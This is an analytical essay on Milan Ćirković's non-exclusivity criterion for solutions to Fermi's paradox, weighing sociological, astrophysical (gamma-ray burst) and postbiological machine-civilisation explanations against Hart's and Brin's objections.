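# Milan Ćirković's argument against sociological solutions to Fermi's paradox, and its bearing on explanations that invoke AI

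## What is Fermi's paradox, and what does Ćirković require of a solution?

Fermi's paradox is the conflict between the time that civilisations have had to spread through the Galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, though the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already raised the problem in print. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, set out to state the strongest version of the paradox in *The Great Silence* (2018), and sorted and graded 36 proposed solutions. One of his tests counts against solutions that need many unrelated civilisations to behave or fail alike. Most sociological solutions need this, because they explain the silence by the motives, politics or behaviour of alien civilisations.

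### The timescales

In an earlier review, *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) estimated that a civilisation would need 10⁶ to 10⁸ years to colonise the Galaxy. Earth is 4.46 billion years old, and he estimated that the median Earth-like planet is 1.9 ± 0.7 billion years older. If intelligence takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, a typical civilisation has had a head start of nearly two billion years on us, and it would need at most a hundred million to colonise the Galaxy.

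The short colonisation times come from calculations like Michael Hart's. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) imagined ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, with each colony later sending out its own ships. If the colonists never paused, their frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Stopovers as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argued that even the maximum colonisation time is under a billion years. A time near that maximum would be much closer to the length of the head start than Ćirković's range is, but still shorter than the head start.

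The age gap rests on work by Charles Lineweaver that is more than twenty years old. In *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, he put the average age of earths around Sun-like stars at 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years, with 74 ± 9 per cent of them older than ours. Later estimates mostly agree. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives mean ages of 7 ± 1 billion years for rocky planets of roughly Sun-like stars in the local Universe and 8 ± 1 billion for those of red dwarfs. In *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023), Madau also found that the Solar System is younger than the median temperate rocky planet in the Sun's neighbourhood.

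Reid (2007), in *Searching for Earth analogues around the nearest stars*, however, estimated that if rocky planets are more common around stars rich in heavy elements, their median age near the Sun is only about 3 billion years. Earth would then be older than most of them, and the typical civilisation would have no head start on ours. The paradox would probably remain, because it requires only that some civilisations have a long enough lead. According to *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, a galaxy of the Milky Way's mass should hold 2 to 3 billion rocky planets around Sun-like stars. If one in a hundred of them were older than Earth by a hundred million years, a civilisation could have started early enough on at least twenty million planets.

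In Ćirković's strong version of the paradox, as Wright (2018) describes it in the review *Milan M. Ćirković*, a solution must explain why the Galaxy is not so full of technology that its presence would be as obvious as a bright night sky. Explaining why nobody has landed here is not enough. Finding one alien civilisation would not solve the paradox either, since the others would still be missing. Wright objects that Ćirković assumes, without justification, that at least some ancient species would by now dominate the Milky Way's energy budget and that we could hardly have failed to notice. In Wright's view, searches have barely begun. This objection seems fair against the strong version but is weaker against Hart's narrower puzzle, which starts from the fact that no extraterrestrials live on Earth. We can establish that fact without a radio telescope.

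### Five assumptions and four families

Long timescales and the lack of any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations form a paradox only when combined with further assumptions, and Ćirković's 2009 review lists five.

Ćirković uses "realism" in a modest sense, to mean that the world is much as careful observation shows it to be, so if we see no traces of aliens, there are none to see. Naturalism excludes supernatural causes. In *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind*, an essay written while the book was forthcoming, Ćirković (2016) treats naturalism as the basis of all science and extends it to the origin of life. He follows Iris Fry in holding that anyone who calls that origin almost a miracle has stopped doing science.

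Copernicanism is the assumption that Earth and its inhabitants are typical of their kind. It implies that intelligence took about as long to evolve here as it usually does. Conclusions drawn from Copernicanism are only as reliable as the facts used with it. Ćirković gives the example of Victorians who believed, based on the astronomy of the day, that Mars was older than Earth, and reasonably concluded that Martians must have better technology.

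Gradualism is the assumption that the processes at work today, at today's rates, explain the past. Applied to the Galaxy, it rules out any earlier epoch when conditions for life were drastically worse. Ćirković trusts it least of the five, partly because what counts as gradual depends on the timescale, and partly because geologists have already had to accept sudden catastrophes such as the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs. In 2009 he called giving it up "by far the lowest price" for a solution.

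The fifth assumption is non-exclusivity, which needs a longer explanation than the others.

Ćirković classifies solutions by the assumption that each abandons. His 2009 review has three families, and his book *The Great Silence* (2018) adds a fourth, the logistic family. According to CERN Courier's review of the book, logistic solutions stem from possible universal limits, whether physical, economic or metabolic. The counts in the table come from the list of hypotheses that Broderick (2019) took from the book for his review.

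| Family | What it gives up | Hypotheses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsist | Realism | 13 | Aliens know of us and keep out of sight, as if Earth were a nature reserve (the Zoo Hypothesis) |
| Rare Earth | Copernicanism | 5 | Complex life needs a combination of conditions that very few planets meet |
| Neocatastrophic | Gradualism | 10 | Galaxy-wide catastrophes held back complex life everywhere until recently (the phase-transition hypothesis) |
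| Logistic | None of these three; it appeals to limits on growth | 8 | Expansion costs more than a civilisation can sustain |

Sociological solutions fall into several families. The Zoo Hypothesis is solipsist, nuclear self-destruction is neocatastrophic, and a deliberate choice to live within available resources would count as logistic. Ćirković can therefore use non-exclusivity to compare solutions within a family as well as between families.

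### The Great Filter

To explain the silence, the economist Robin Hanson asked where the difficulty lies in getting from dead matter to star-faring life. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) lists nine steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and an explosion of colonisation. As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed all nine, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. Hanson calls whatever makes the whole sequence so improbable the Great Filter.

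The silence is no threat to us if the hard step was an early one, such as the first cell. But if the hard step is still to come, something stops nearly every civilisation at about our stage, and we should expect it to stop us too. Hanson concluded that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because every early step that turns out to be easy means that more of the filter lies in our future.

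The term "Great Filter" refers to an improbability without specifying its cause. Non-exclusivity constrains the cause, and it is much harder to satisfy for late steps than for early ones. If life hardly ever begins, a million sterile planets require no coincidence, because we would expect each one to be sterile. But each civilisation that already has the means to travel is another chance for somebody to break the silence.

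### Non-exclusivity

The requirement that a solution hold for every species, at every time after it becomes able to travel through space, goes back to Hart. He considered the suggestion that advanced civilisations care for spiritual contemplation and have no interest in space. That might explain perfectly well why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, he wrote, but cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC might have had other interests. Even if the Vegans never changed, their temperament would not explain why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius or Altair stayed at home. A mechanism that works 90 per cent of the time is not enough. Hart thought it possible that one or two civilisations had destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, but implausible that every one of 10,000 had. Wright and colleagues call overlooking this variety the "monocultural fallacy".

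David Brin, an astronomer and science-fiction writer, turned the objection into a principle in his 1983 survey of the paradox. Ćirković's 2016 essay quotes it: "diversity will tend to prevail unless there exists a mechanism to enforce conformity". Brin offered the principle tentatively and applied it to the idea that civilisations exhaust their resources before they can spread. He replied that even if some were wasteful, at least a few would see the shortage coming and plan for it. Under Brin's wording, a solution can meet the objection by supplying a mechanism that enforces conformity, a possibility that Hart's wording does not stress.

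Ćirković restates the principle as an economy of causes, meaning that one should prefer solutions that rest on few independent causes. Somewhat awkwardly, he calls a solution "exclusive" if it needs a great many separate causes all working to the same effect, and "non-exclusive" if it needs few. His 2009 example of a non-exclusive solution is a gamma-ray burst, an extremely energetic cosmic explosion that could cause extinctions across a large part of the Galaxy at once.

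The 2016 essay contrasts two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, every civilisation destroys itself once it develops nuclear or biological weapons, so the same disaster must happen independently on millions of planets. Under hypothesis B, the first civilisation to arise quarantines all the later ones and keeps them apart. Only A is exclusive. Ćirković constructed B for this contrast from ideas he calls far-fetched, and he does not ask anyone to believe it.

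B is still useful as an example because it is a sociological solution that meets the requirement. The requirement counts against solutions that need many independent causes. A solution can rely on a motive if only one civilisation has to have it and that civilisation can impose the result on all the others. B is still open to the other half of Hart's objection, because the first civilisation would have to maintain its policy without a lapse for as long as there was anyone to confine. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques (2016)* points out that a single message or spacecraft is enough to break such an embargo.

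Some arithmetic with illustrative figures shows why the number of causes matters so much. If *n* civilisations develop independently and each stays silent with probability *p*, all of them stay silent with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000, and on average ten of the thousand would make themselves known. For even odds of complete silence, *p* would have to be about 0.9993. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same point in remarking that the self-destruction of 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox.

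Suppose instead that a single cause silences every civilisation if it operates at all, and that it has a one in ten chance of operating. The probability of silence from that cause is then 0.1, whether there are a thousand civilisations or a million.

Multiplying the probabilities in the first case assumes that civilisations choose independently. If a common pressure pushes them all towards the same choice, the case comes to resemble the second one, and the question becomes whether such a pressure exists and how many civilisations would escape it. A motive could also account for the silence if civilisations were scarce. If there were only five, each staying silent with probability *p* = 0.99, all five would stay silent with probability 0.95. But scarcity would then explain most of the silence, leaving very little for the motive to explain.

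### A relative of Occam's razor

In the 2016 essay, Ćirković distinguishes non-exclusivity from Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two explanations. Non-exclusivity concerns how many times a cause has to act, not how simple the hypothesis is. Self-destruction is a simple cause, but it would have to act separately on something like a billion planets. The quarantine is complicated but has to come about only once. He sees no rational ground for preferring self-destruction merely because it is simple.

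His other reason is that Occam's razor works only when all else is equal. Chemists could use it to choose oxidation over phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were once thought to release, because they agreed on the facts of combustion. Nobody can hold all else equal across unknown biospheres scattered over the Galaxy and billions of years.

The first reason is stronger. The second seems to count equally against tallying independent causes, which also requires comparing those unknown biospheres and judging which of their histories are separate. Ćirković himself had called non-exclusivity "a principle of causal parsimony" in 2009, which makes it at least closely related to the razor.

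Ćirković writes that non-exclusivity "might not be true", and that whether it is true is a contingent fact about the history of the Milky Way that later research may settle. Until then, he uses it together with the other four assumptions to sort hypotheses. Failing the test counts against a solution but does not refute it. He keeps even the Hermit Hypothesis, on which intelligent beings never leave home or become detectable, as an option "if all else fails". In the 2009 review, he conceded that nobody had yet found a clearly non-exclusive solution that also satisfied all the other requirements.

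## Why does the book reject explanations by alien motives, and are its own preferences better?

When they first hear of Fermi's paradox, many people answer that the aliens do not want to talk to us. Ćirković calls this the Hermit Hypothesis and examines it at length in *The Great Silence*, although he thinks it very unlikely. The hypothesis has to explain why we see no evidence of alien travel and no accidental traces, as well as why we receive no messages.

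### The Hermit Hypothesis

The hypothesis has to rely on what civilisations want, because nothing physical seems to keep them at home. Ćirković imagines a Galaxy with about one marble-sized rock in every cubic kilometre. Fast travel would be impossible for everyone there, and that single cause would explain the silence. Real space is not like that, so under the hypothesis each civilisation must be choosing to stay silent.

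That choice has to bind every individual and group in the civilisation. Ćirković thinks technology makes this harder, since it has tended to put more power in private hands. The average European in 2018, for example, had resources at least comparable to those of an aristocrat in 1218. If the same trend holds elsewhere, the civilisations most capable of interstellar travel would find it hardest to stop a dissenting group from attempting it.

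Shkurko (2024), in *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, points out that a variety of motives practically guarantees that somebody will undertake a project, but only if one actor can do it alone. A project that needs most of the population requires coordination, and one that lasts for centuries requires each generation to keep wanting it. A civilisation with many would-be explorers might therefore still stay at home. Shkurko doubts that this stops everyone, because economic and technological growth lets smaller groups undertake large projects.

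Staying silent also takes effort. Earth's city lights and radio transmissions have already made us detectable, although nobody decided that they should, and Copernicanism implies that other young civilisations would reveal themselves too. Hermits would have to suppress such traces, and spend resources on doing so, over immense periods. Ćirković sees no way to achieve this without total control of society. The strength of the objection depends on how sensitive our instruments are, since hermits need not hide traces too faint for us to detect. Ćirković allows for this, and remarks that we should then expect a discovery whenever a more sensitive detector starts operating.

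He also complains that the hypothesis depends on details of alien societies that nobody can know. We understand the organisation of human societies so poorly, he argues, that general claims about advanced civilisations sound preposterous. The same ignorance weakens the objection that some societies would be exceptions, because nobody knows that alien societies vary enough to produce them. But that objection needs only a few exceptions, while the Hermit Hypothesis needs there to be none, and the one technological species we know has produced a great variety of motives.

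Wright and colleagues called the neglect of this variety the monocultural fallacy, and found it even in explanations that begin with a physical limit. One argument they discuss is that a civilisation whose use of resources grows exponentially would eventually need its territory to expand faster than light, and must then collapse or deliberately stop growing. All civilisations would face this limit without any coincidence, but it explains the silence only if every one of them responds by giving up colonisation before spreading far enough for us to notice.

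### Dictatorship and nuclear war

The total control that hermits would need also features in another of the book's hypotheses, Introvert Big Brother. Under this hypothesis, all civilisations slip into permanent totalitarianism, and they might converge on it because of threats to their survival. A society that fears for its survival may accept universal surveillance as protection, and a later government can use the same system for oppression. Ćirković calls this state an attractor among the possible histories of a civilisation. He suggests that many kinds of crisis could lead to it and that few routes, if any, lead out once the technology is good enough.

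An attractor could be the mechanism that Brin's principle requires, one that enforces conformity on civilisations that have never met. Ćirković nevertheless counts the hypothesis as exclusive, because he thinks political developments on different planets are extremely unlikely to be correlated. This seems too quick, since independent histories can end in the same state if that state is easy to enter and hard to leave.

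His better objection is that totalitarian rule would have to be almost impossible to escape. Unlike extinction, such rule can end, and the typical civilisation would have to stay quiet for its whole head start of nearly two billion years. Even if the chance of overthrow were only one in a million per thousand years, about 85 per cent of regimes would fall within 1.9 billion years. A dictatorship also doesn't have to be introverted. Ćirković notes that oppressive societies built most of the great monuments of the past, and wonders whether a totalitarian state might arrange nearby stars into a portrait of its leader.

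Nuclear self-destruction does not have this problem with duration. In his 2009 review, Ćirković observed that this explanation was probably more popular during the Cold War, and that a change of mood on Earth doesn't make it less likely elsewhere. The objection is again that one planet's politics has no link to another's, and he has the same doubts about self-destruction through newer technologies, including AI. He also mentions, as a vague argument against the nuclear explanation, that humanity had by then survived for more than sixty years with nuclear weapons.

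A common pressure could make up for the missing link. Shkurko considers da Silva's proposal that all technological societies pass through a bottleneck, and offers his own version of it. The danger begins when a society's institutions can produce and use weapons of mass destruction, which on Earth he dates to the early 1960s. It ends with the first self-sufficient space colonies, perhaps a few hundred or a thousand years later. In between, a society may create dangers faster than it learns to control them. This would explain why the risk is high everywhere, but explaining the silence requires that almost no society gets through, and Shkurko finds no reliable grounds to think failure is inevitable. Da Silva's main evidence for the bottleneck is the silence, so using the bottleneck to explain the silence would be circular.

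### One zookeeper or many

One version of a hypothesis can pass the non-exclusivity test while another fails it. In 2009, Ćirković wrote that the Zoo Hypothesis fails because it presumes large-scale cultural uniformity. But in 2016 he illustrated a non-exclusive solution with a quarantine run by the first civilisation to arise, which is also a zoo. In *The Great Silence*, he takes a position in between, that agreement among a few zookeepers is a much weaker assumption than uniform behaviour across the Galaxy.

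These verdicts are consistent if the test applies to a particular causal history rather than a named hypothesis. The zoo hypothesis then passes if the zoo has one founder but fails if many civilisations maintain it by separate choices. But this lets anyone rescue a sociological solution by adding an enforcer. The argument then depends on whether such an enforcer is likely, which non-exclusivity does not help to determine.

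Resource exhaustion has also had a mixed reception. Brin thought it failed the test, but Ćirković's 2009 review called a different version non-exclusive, because a single early wave of colonisation could strip a large part of the Galaxy and leave latecomers like us in the depleted region. Three philosophers who reviewed the book in 2020 again judged that resource exhaustion fails.

### The phase-transition hypothesis

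Ćirković prefers an explanation based on astrophysics rather than alien motives. Annis (1999), in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, proposed that gamma-ray bursts repeatedly wiped out land life across the Galaxy until recently, so intelligence never had time to evolve.

Astronomers see about 300 bursts a year. Annis divided these among roughly a billion galaxies, which gives each galaxy one burst every three million years on average. The likely sources have become rarer as star formation has declined, so he assumed that the rate fell exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 2.5 billion years. This gives a present interval of about 220 million years between bursts in our Galaxy. He explicitly assumed that each burst is lethal to land life throughout the Galaxy, and suggested damage to the ozone layer as the most likely mechanism. He estimated from Earth's history that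 evolution on land needs about 100 million years to produce sufficiently complex animals and another 100 million to produce intelligence.

As long as gamma-ray bursts came every few million years, no planet had enough time for intelligence to evolve. Once the interval approached 200 million years, intelligence became possible all over the Galaxy, much as water starts to freeze once it is cold enough. Annis thought an advanced civilisation would probably survive a burst, so later bursts would not undo the change. He predicted that intelligent life would fill the Galaxy within another 100 million years.

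The hypothesis passes the test because one burst affects many planets, whatever their inhabitants are like. According to *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007), the extinctions should coincide to within about 10,000 years, the time the radiation takes to travel. *Cosmic Irony* compares this to resetting clocks that run at different speeds on different planets.

If the hypothesis is right, other civilisations should be about as advanced as ours, not two billion years ahead. Ćirković concluded in 2009 that this strengthens the case for present-day SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He acknowledged the drawback that we must be living in a special epoch. This is in some tension with Copernicanism, though less than it first appears, because every civilisation of the first wave would live in the same epoch.

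How sharp the transition was depends on how regularly the bursts came. If they came at random, some intervals were much longer than average. The table shows how often an interval would have been long enough for intelligence to evolve, based on Annis's decay rate and his estimate of the present interval.

| Time before present | Average interval | Chance that an interval exceeds 200 million years | Chance that it exceeds 400 million years |
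|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 4 million years | Negligible | Negligible |
| 5 billion years | 30 million years | 0.1% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 2 billion years | 100 million years | 13% | 2% |
| Now | 220 million years | 40% | 16% |

If bursts were as frequent as they were two billion years ago, a billion years would contain about ten intervals between them, and at least one would probably exceed 200 million years. Civilisations could have arisen during that interval on planets that were already as old as Earth is now, and later bursts would not have stopped them. The hypothesis is more plausible if intelligence needs the full 400 million years that life has been on land, but Annis rejected that figure as an overestimate.

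*Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether the bursts are lethal enough. Some researchers calculate that bursts are frequent enough to eradicate life out to Earth's distance from the galactic center and beyond. Others reply that tardigrades and other hardy organisms would survive unless a burst was close enough to boil the oceans. Their survival would not contradict Annis's model, which requires only the repeated loss of most life on land.

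The frequency of extinction-level gamma-ray bursts is also uncertain. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) considers a model in which that exceptionally bright burst came from a narrow jet. If the model is correct, every part of the Galaxy suffers an extinction-level burst about once in 500 million years. By Annis's estimate, this is ample time for intelligence to arise, so bursts could have suppressed it only in an earlier period, when they were more frequent. Narrow jets would also weaken the strongest part of the hypothesis, because each jet hits only the planets in its path and extinctions would therefore come at different times on different planets. At a steady rate of one burst per 500 million years, about 2 per cent of planets would escape for two billion years.

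*Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026) reports simulations of galaxies that include extinctions from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. In these simulations, the rate at which planets accumulate habitable time rises with star formation but falls in the late universe, because extinctions remove living planets faster than new ones form. This decline is not the recent improvement that the phase-transition hypothesis requires, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because the total could fall while the surviving planets had longer quiet periods.

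Ćirković conceded in 2009 that pockets of old habitable planets could have escaped the bursts. He raises the same difficulty against explanations by motive, since a few exceptions would be enough to break the silence. The phase transition still has an advantage over the Hermit Hypothesis, because a planet that escapes the bursts has yet to evolve intelligence, whereas a hermit civilisation that changes its mind may be ready to travel.

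### Is gradualism the cheapest thing to give up?

The philosophers who reviewed the book in 2020 argued that no plausible solution can meet all of Ćirković's standards, so the standards need revision. They listed 37 hypotheses, the book's 36 plus the Hermit Hypothesis, and marked which assumptions each breaks. Every hypothesis breaks at least one, and 22 break non-exclusivity.

Ćirković had already granted in 2009 that every family of solutions gives up at least one assumption, which is almost inevitable because he derives the paradox from those assumptions. The reviewers' list is more damaging because it has the Hermit Hypothesis violating only non-exclusivity and the phase transition violating only gradualism, so the two are tied on a simple count.

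Ćirković's preference therefore depends on how much each assumption is worth keeping. He has a good historical case for giving up gradualism. Besides the geologists' experience, he cites the steady-state theory of the universe, which was strictly gradualist and lost to the Big Bang theory. He has no comparable historical evidence for keeping non-exclusivity, and the case for it is strong only if there are many civilisations.

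Besides the phase transition, another partly physical explanation is Wright's suggestion that near-complete Dyson spheres, structures that capture most of a star's light, may be rare for a mixture of economic, engineering and physical reasons. Any physical reasons would apply to every civilization. The rarity of these spheres would help explain Ćirković's strong version of the paradox, but it would not answer Hart's question of why nobody has settled here.

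Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord go further in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and deny that there is a paradox. In their toy example, the probability of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we replace every factor with its average of 0.1, we expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we sample the factors from their full range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny. When they sampled from researchers' published estimates of the real factors, the mean was 53 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but there was a 30 per cent chance that the expected number was below one.

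On this view, explaining the silence requires only admitting that we do not know how often life begins, without invoking reclusive civilisations or gamma-ray bursts or asserting that Earth is special. But in his 2009 review, Ćirković takes the rapid appearance of life on the young Earth as strong evidence that life is common. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord follow an earlier argument that such evidence is weak, because observers can find themselves only on a planet where life did begin. This seems right, and it undermines the assumption that there are many civilisations whose silence needs explaining.

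Shkurko finds extreme rarity implausible. The observable universe has perhaps 10²² planets, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the probability of a civilisation per planet were so close to one in 10²² that only ours arose. This argument is weaker for the Galaxy, where he puts the number of planets in the trillions. Any probability well below 10⁻¹² would probably leave us alone here, even one billions of times higher than 10⁻²², so our being alone in the Galaxy would not require such a coincidence. Shkurko still defends a role for social science. He rates explanations by motive as the least plausible of the social ones, and concludes that civilisations are probably rare enough for ordinary social barriers to keep them out of sight. He expects this to be temporary, because some will eventually get past the barriers.

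### Searching for rarity or concealment

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, reduces the choice to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", meaning that either other civilisations are hiding from us or very few have existed. He leans towards rarity, because he sees no reason why many independent civilisations would all obey a rule to stay hidden. He also proposes looking for technosignatures, observable traces of technology, that might distinguish the two possibilities.

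Radio searches can find only civilisations whose signals are reaching us now. Crawford supposes, very optimistically, that one civilisation arises in the Galaxy every year and lasts for a thousand years. Only about a thousand would exist now, the nearest probably several thousand light years away, but some ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history. A search for artefacts in the Solar System could find traces of visits from any time in the last 4.5 billion years.

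Zookeepers could presumably avoid leaving artefacts behind, but they would find it harder to keep out microscopic debris from industry in other planetary systems. Starlight pushes this debris, known as Arkhipov particles, into interstellar space, and some of it could end up in lunar soil. Finding it there would show that others have built things in space, even if they never came here. Its absence would be evidence that such civilisations are rare, but only if we could estimate how much debris to expect.

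Crawford also proposes using telescopes to look for signs of life in the atmospheres of distant planets. If rich biospheres are common but technology is absent, that would hint at concealment. He acknowledges that it would fit equally well with a Great Filter between complex life and technology. A phase transition that had only just begun could also look much the same. Crawford thinks resolving the ambiguity may take interstellar probes.

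## Would civilisations of machines stay silent?

The explanations so far have assumed that aliens are living creatures with politics somewhat like ours. In 2003 the historian of science Steven Dick argued that cultural evolution may instead have produced "a postbiological universe in which machines are the predominant intelligence". The timescales of the paradox support him. Humans built electronic computers within decades of building radios, and a typical civilisation elsewhere would have had nearly two billion years to go further. Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* presents a popular version of the idea, in which biological intelligence may be only a brief phase before machines take over.

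In his 2009 review, Ćirković quotes Dick and concludes that territoriality and the drive to fill every available niche lose their relevance once evolution becomes postbiological, because both come from natural selection among organisms. If so, the spread of humans across the Earth doesn't imply that aliens must spread through the Galaxy.

An opposing argument is that machines are better suited to space than organisms are, so selection among civilisations would favour the machines that expand. This requires only some variety and the ability to make copies, not an inherited drive. If 999 machine civilisations stay in their home systems and one keeps copying itself, after a hundred million years nearly every occupied planetary system belongs to that one. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, adds that settlers may leave gaps because some worlds suit them better than others,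 but that these differences probably matter less to self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material they find.

The two claims are compatible, since the first is about typical machine civilisations and the second is about exceptions. But an explanation of the silence has to account for the exceptions too, so the second claim is a stronger objection to the idea of a Galaxy full of contented machines.

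Selection might also favour restraint. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do, and that cooperation becomes more adaptive as safety and wealth increase. This could plausibly make a society of machines peaceful, but it is less clear why it would stop the machines from spreading. Cooperation also makes large projects easier, and a lineage that has moved a thousand light years away depends very little on the goodwill of those it left behind.

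### Turning inward, moving out and waiting

In several proposals, machines survive for billions of years without our noticing them. The vaguest is transcendence, in which advanced civilisations turn into something we would not recognise. John Smart's transcension hypothesis (2012) proposes a mechanism, in which civilisations pursue ever denser and more efficient computation at smaller and smaller scales until they end up in something like a black hole. According to the title of Smart's paper, they "invariably" leave our universe.

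Smart compares the process to biological development, in which embryos of one species pass through the same stages without deciding to. If civilisations develop under such a law, the proposal satisfies non-exclusivity, because one cause accounts for all of them. But nobody has watched a civilisation complete the process, and the trend towards smaller and denser computers on Earth is weak evidence for a law that allows no exceptions.

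Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, raises a simpler difficulty in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). He points out that a civilisation could devote nearly everything to inward computation and still send out a few probes. Even if Smart is right that most resources go inward, whether the civilisation stays silent depends on how it uses the rest.

Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed in 2006 that advanced civilisations migrate to the cold outer Galaxy because computers can run more efficiently there. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. This minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a hundredth as much at 3 kelvin. Civilisations that care mainly about processing information would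 therefore move outwards as their computing grew, away from the regions that most searches have covered.

Ćirković concedes that this hypothesis "modestly violates" non-exclusivity. "Modestly" seems fair for the reason to move, since the temperature gradient is the same for every civilisation. But computers also need energy and materials, and stars and heavy elements are more plentiful nearer the galactic centre. A civilisation that wanted the most computation in total, not just the most per joule, would have a reason to keep mining the inner Galaxy after moving its computers outward.

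The third proposal is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković suggested that civilisations are dormant until the universe cools. The cosmic background is now at 2.7 kelvin and should approach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin as the universe expands. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation that saved its fuel until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with it. A gain that large might justify a delay of even trillions of years.

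Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the calculation wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy only by heating the cosmic background. A computer can also transfer entropy to the vast physical systems around us that are far from maximum entropy, at a rate of one bit for each bit erased. That rate does not improve as the sky gets colder. Their argument looks sound, and if it is, a civilisation gains no such advantage by waiting.

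Even with the original physics, sleepers would have trouble staying inconspicuous. Every star that burns while they sleep wastes fuel, and a new civilisation might use up their reserves, so they would have good reasons to leave guards and perhaps to put out stars. One ancient civilisation guarding the whole Galaxy would satisfy non-exclusivity, like the zoo with a single founder, but the hypothesis would then need a reason why that civilisation has left the Sun burning.

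### Does a shared incentive count as one cause?

The outer-Galaxy and waiting hypotheses have an advantage over the Hermit Hypothesis because they start from a physical fact that holds on every planet. Whether this gives them a single cause depends on how that fact affects civilisations. A gamma-ray burst kills its victims regardless of what they want, but the energy needed to erase a bit affects what a civilisation does only if it values computing highly, values it above other uses of its resources, and can get its dissenters to cooperate.

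So all civilisations share the incentive but don't all respond to it in the same way. A strong incentive makes their responses correlated, which helps explain the silence, but if there are thousands of civilisations, even one exception in a thousand would probably break it.

An incentive comes closer to a single cause when ignoring it is fatal. If civilisations that computed in warm places soon died out, all the survivors would be in the cold, whatever they had originally wanted. But thermodynamics doesn't imply that they would die out. A civilisation that computes inefficiently gets less computation for its energy but can carry on for as long as its stars last. If it uses that time to spread, it may end up with more resources than its more efficient neighbours.

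Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) avoids the problem by appealing to a limit on technology instead of an incentive. Applying a principle of "radical mundanity", Corbet prefers a Galaxy with a modest number of civilisations, none of them technologically very advanced. If nature sets a low ceiling on technology, the silence has a single cause and doesn't depend on what any civilisation chooses. But this explanation requires a ceiling low enough to rule out even slow, small self-replicating probes, which is much harder to believe than one that rules out starships.

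### Popov and Ivliev on rational machines

In a May 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, the astrophysicist Sergei Popov offered a different reason why machines might not spread across the Galaxy. According to Ivliev's summary, civilisations become too complex for their members to steer, so they delegate more and more large decisions to AI, and a rational AI would see little point in expanding if the main motives were prestige and romance.

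Popov's proposal has two steps. The first is that growing complexity could push civilisations that have never met towards handing over control to AIs. This common pressure might satisfy Brin's demand for a mechanism to enforce conformity. The second step assumes that rational AIs, once in control, all reach the same decision about expansion.

Ivliev accepts that AI might end prestige projects but rejects the second step, because what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge, or to study distant living planets, has reasons other than glory to send probes. Another possible reason, from Ćirković's 2009 review, is that sending matter inscribed with a message can be an efficient way to communicate between stars. Ivliev therefore argues that universal refusal is a strong assumption, since advanced civilisations need not share values and a single old one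 that expanded could seed a large region within millions of years.

Ivliev's estimates concern civilisations whose AI-run industry can maintain and extend itself away from the home planet, a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. A civilisation past the threshold might launch 10-kilogram probes at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Each would carry 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre in nine hours at Earth's distance from the Sun. About 10,000 planetary systems lie within 100 light years, so one launch a year would cover them all in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. Crossing the Galaxy would take about ten million years.

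These figures rest on optimistic engineering assumptions. The kinetic energy excludes losses at launch and the energy the probe needs to stop at its destination, and a 10-kilogram package that can turn an asteroid into two more spacecraft would be very hard to build. Still, a civilisation that runs industry in space could easily supply a thousand times as much energy. The argument depends much more on whether such a civilisation would want the probes.

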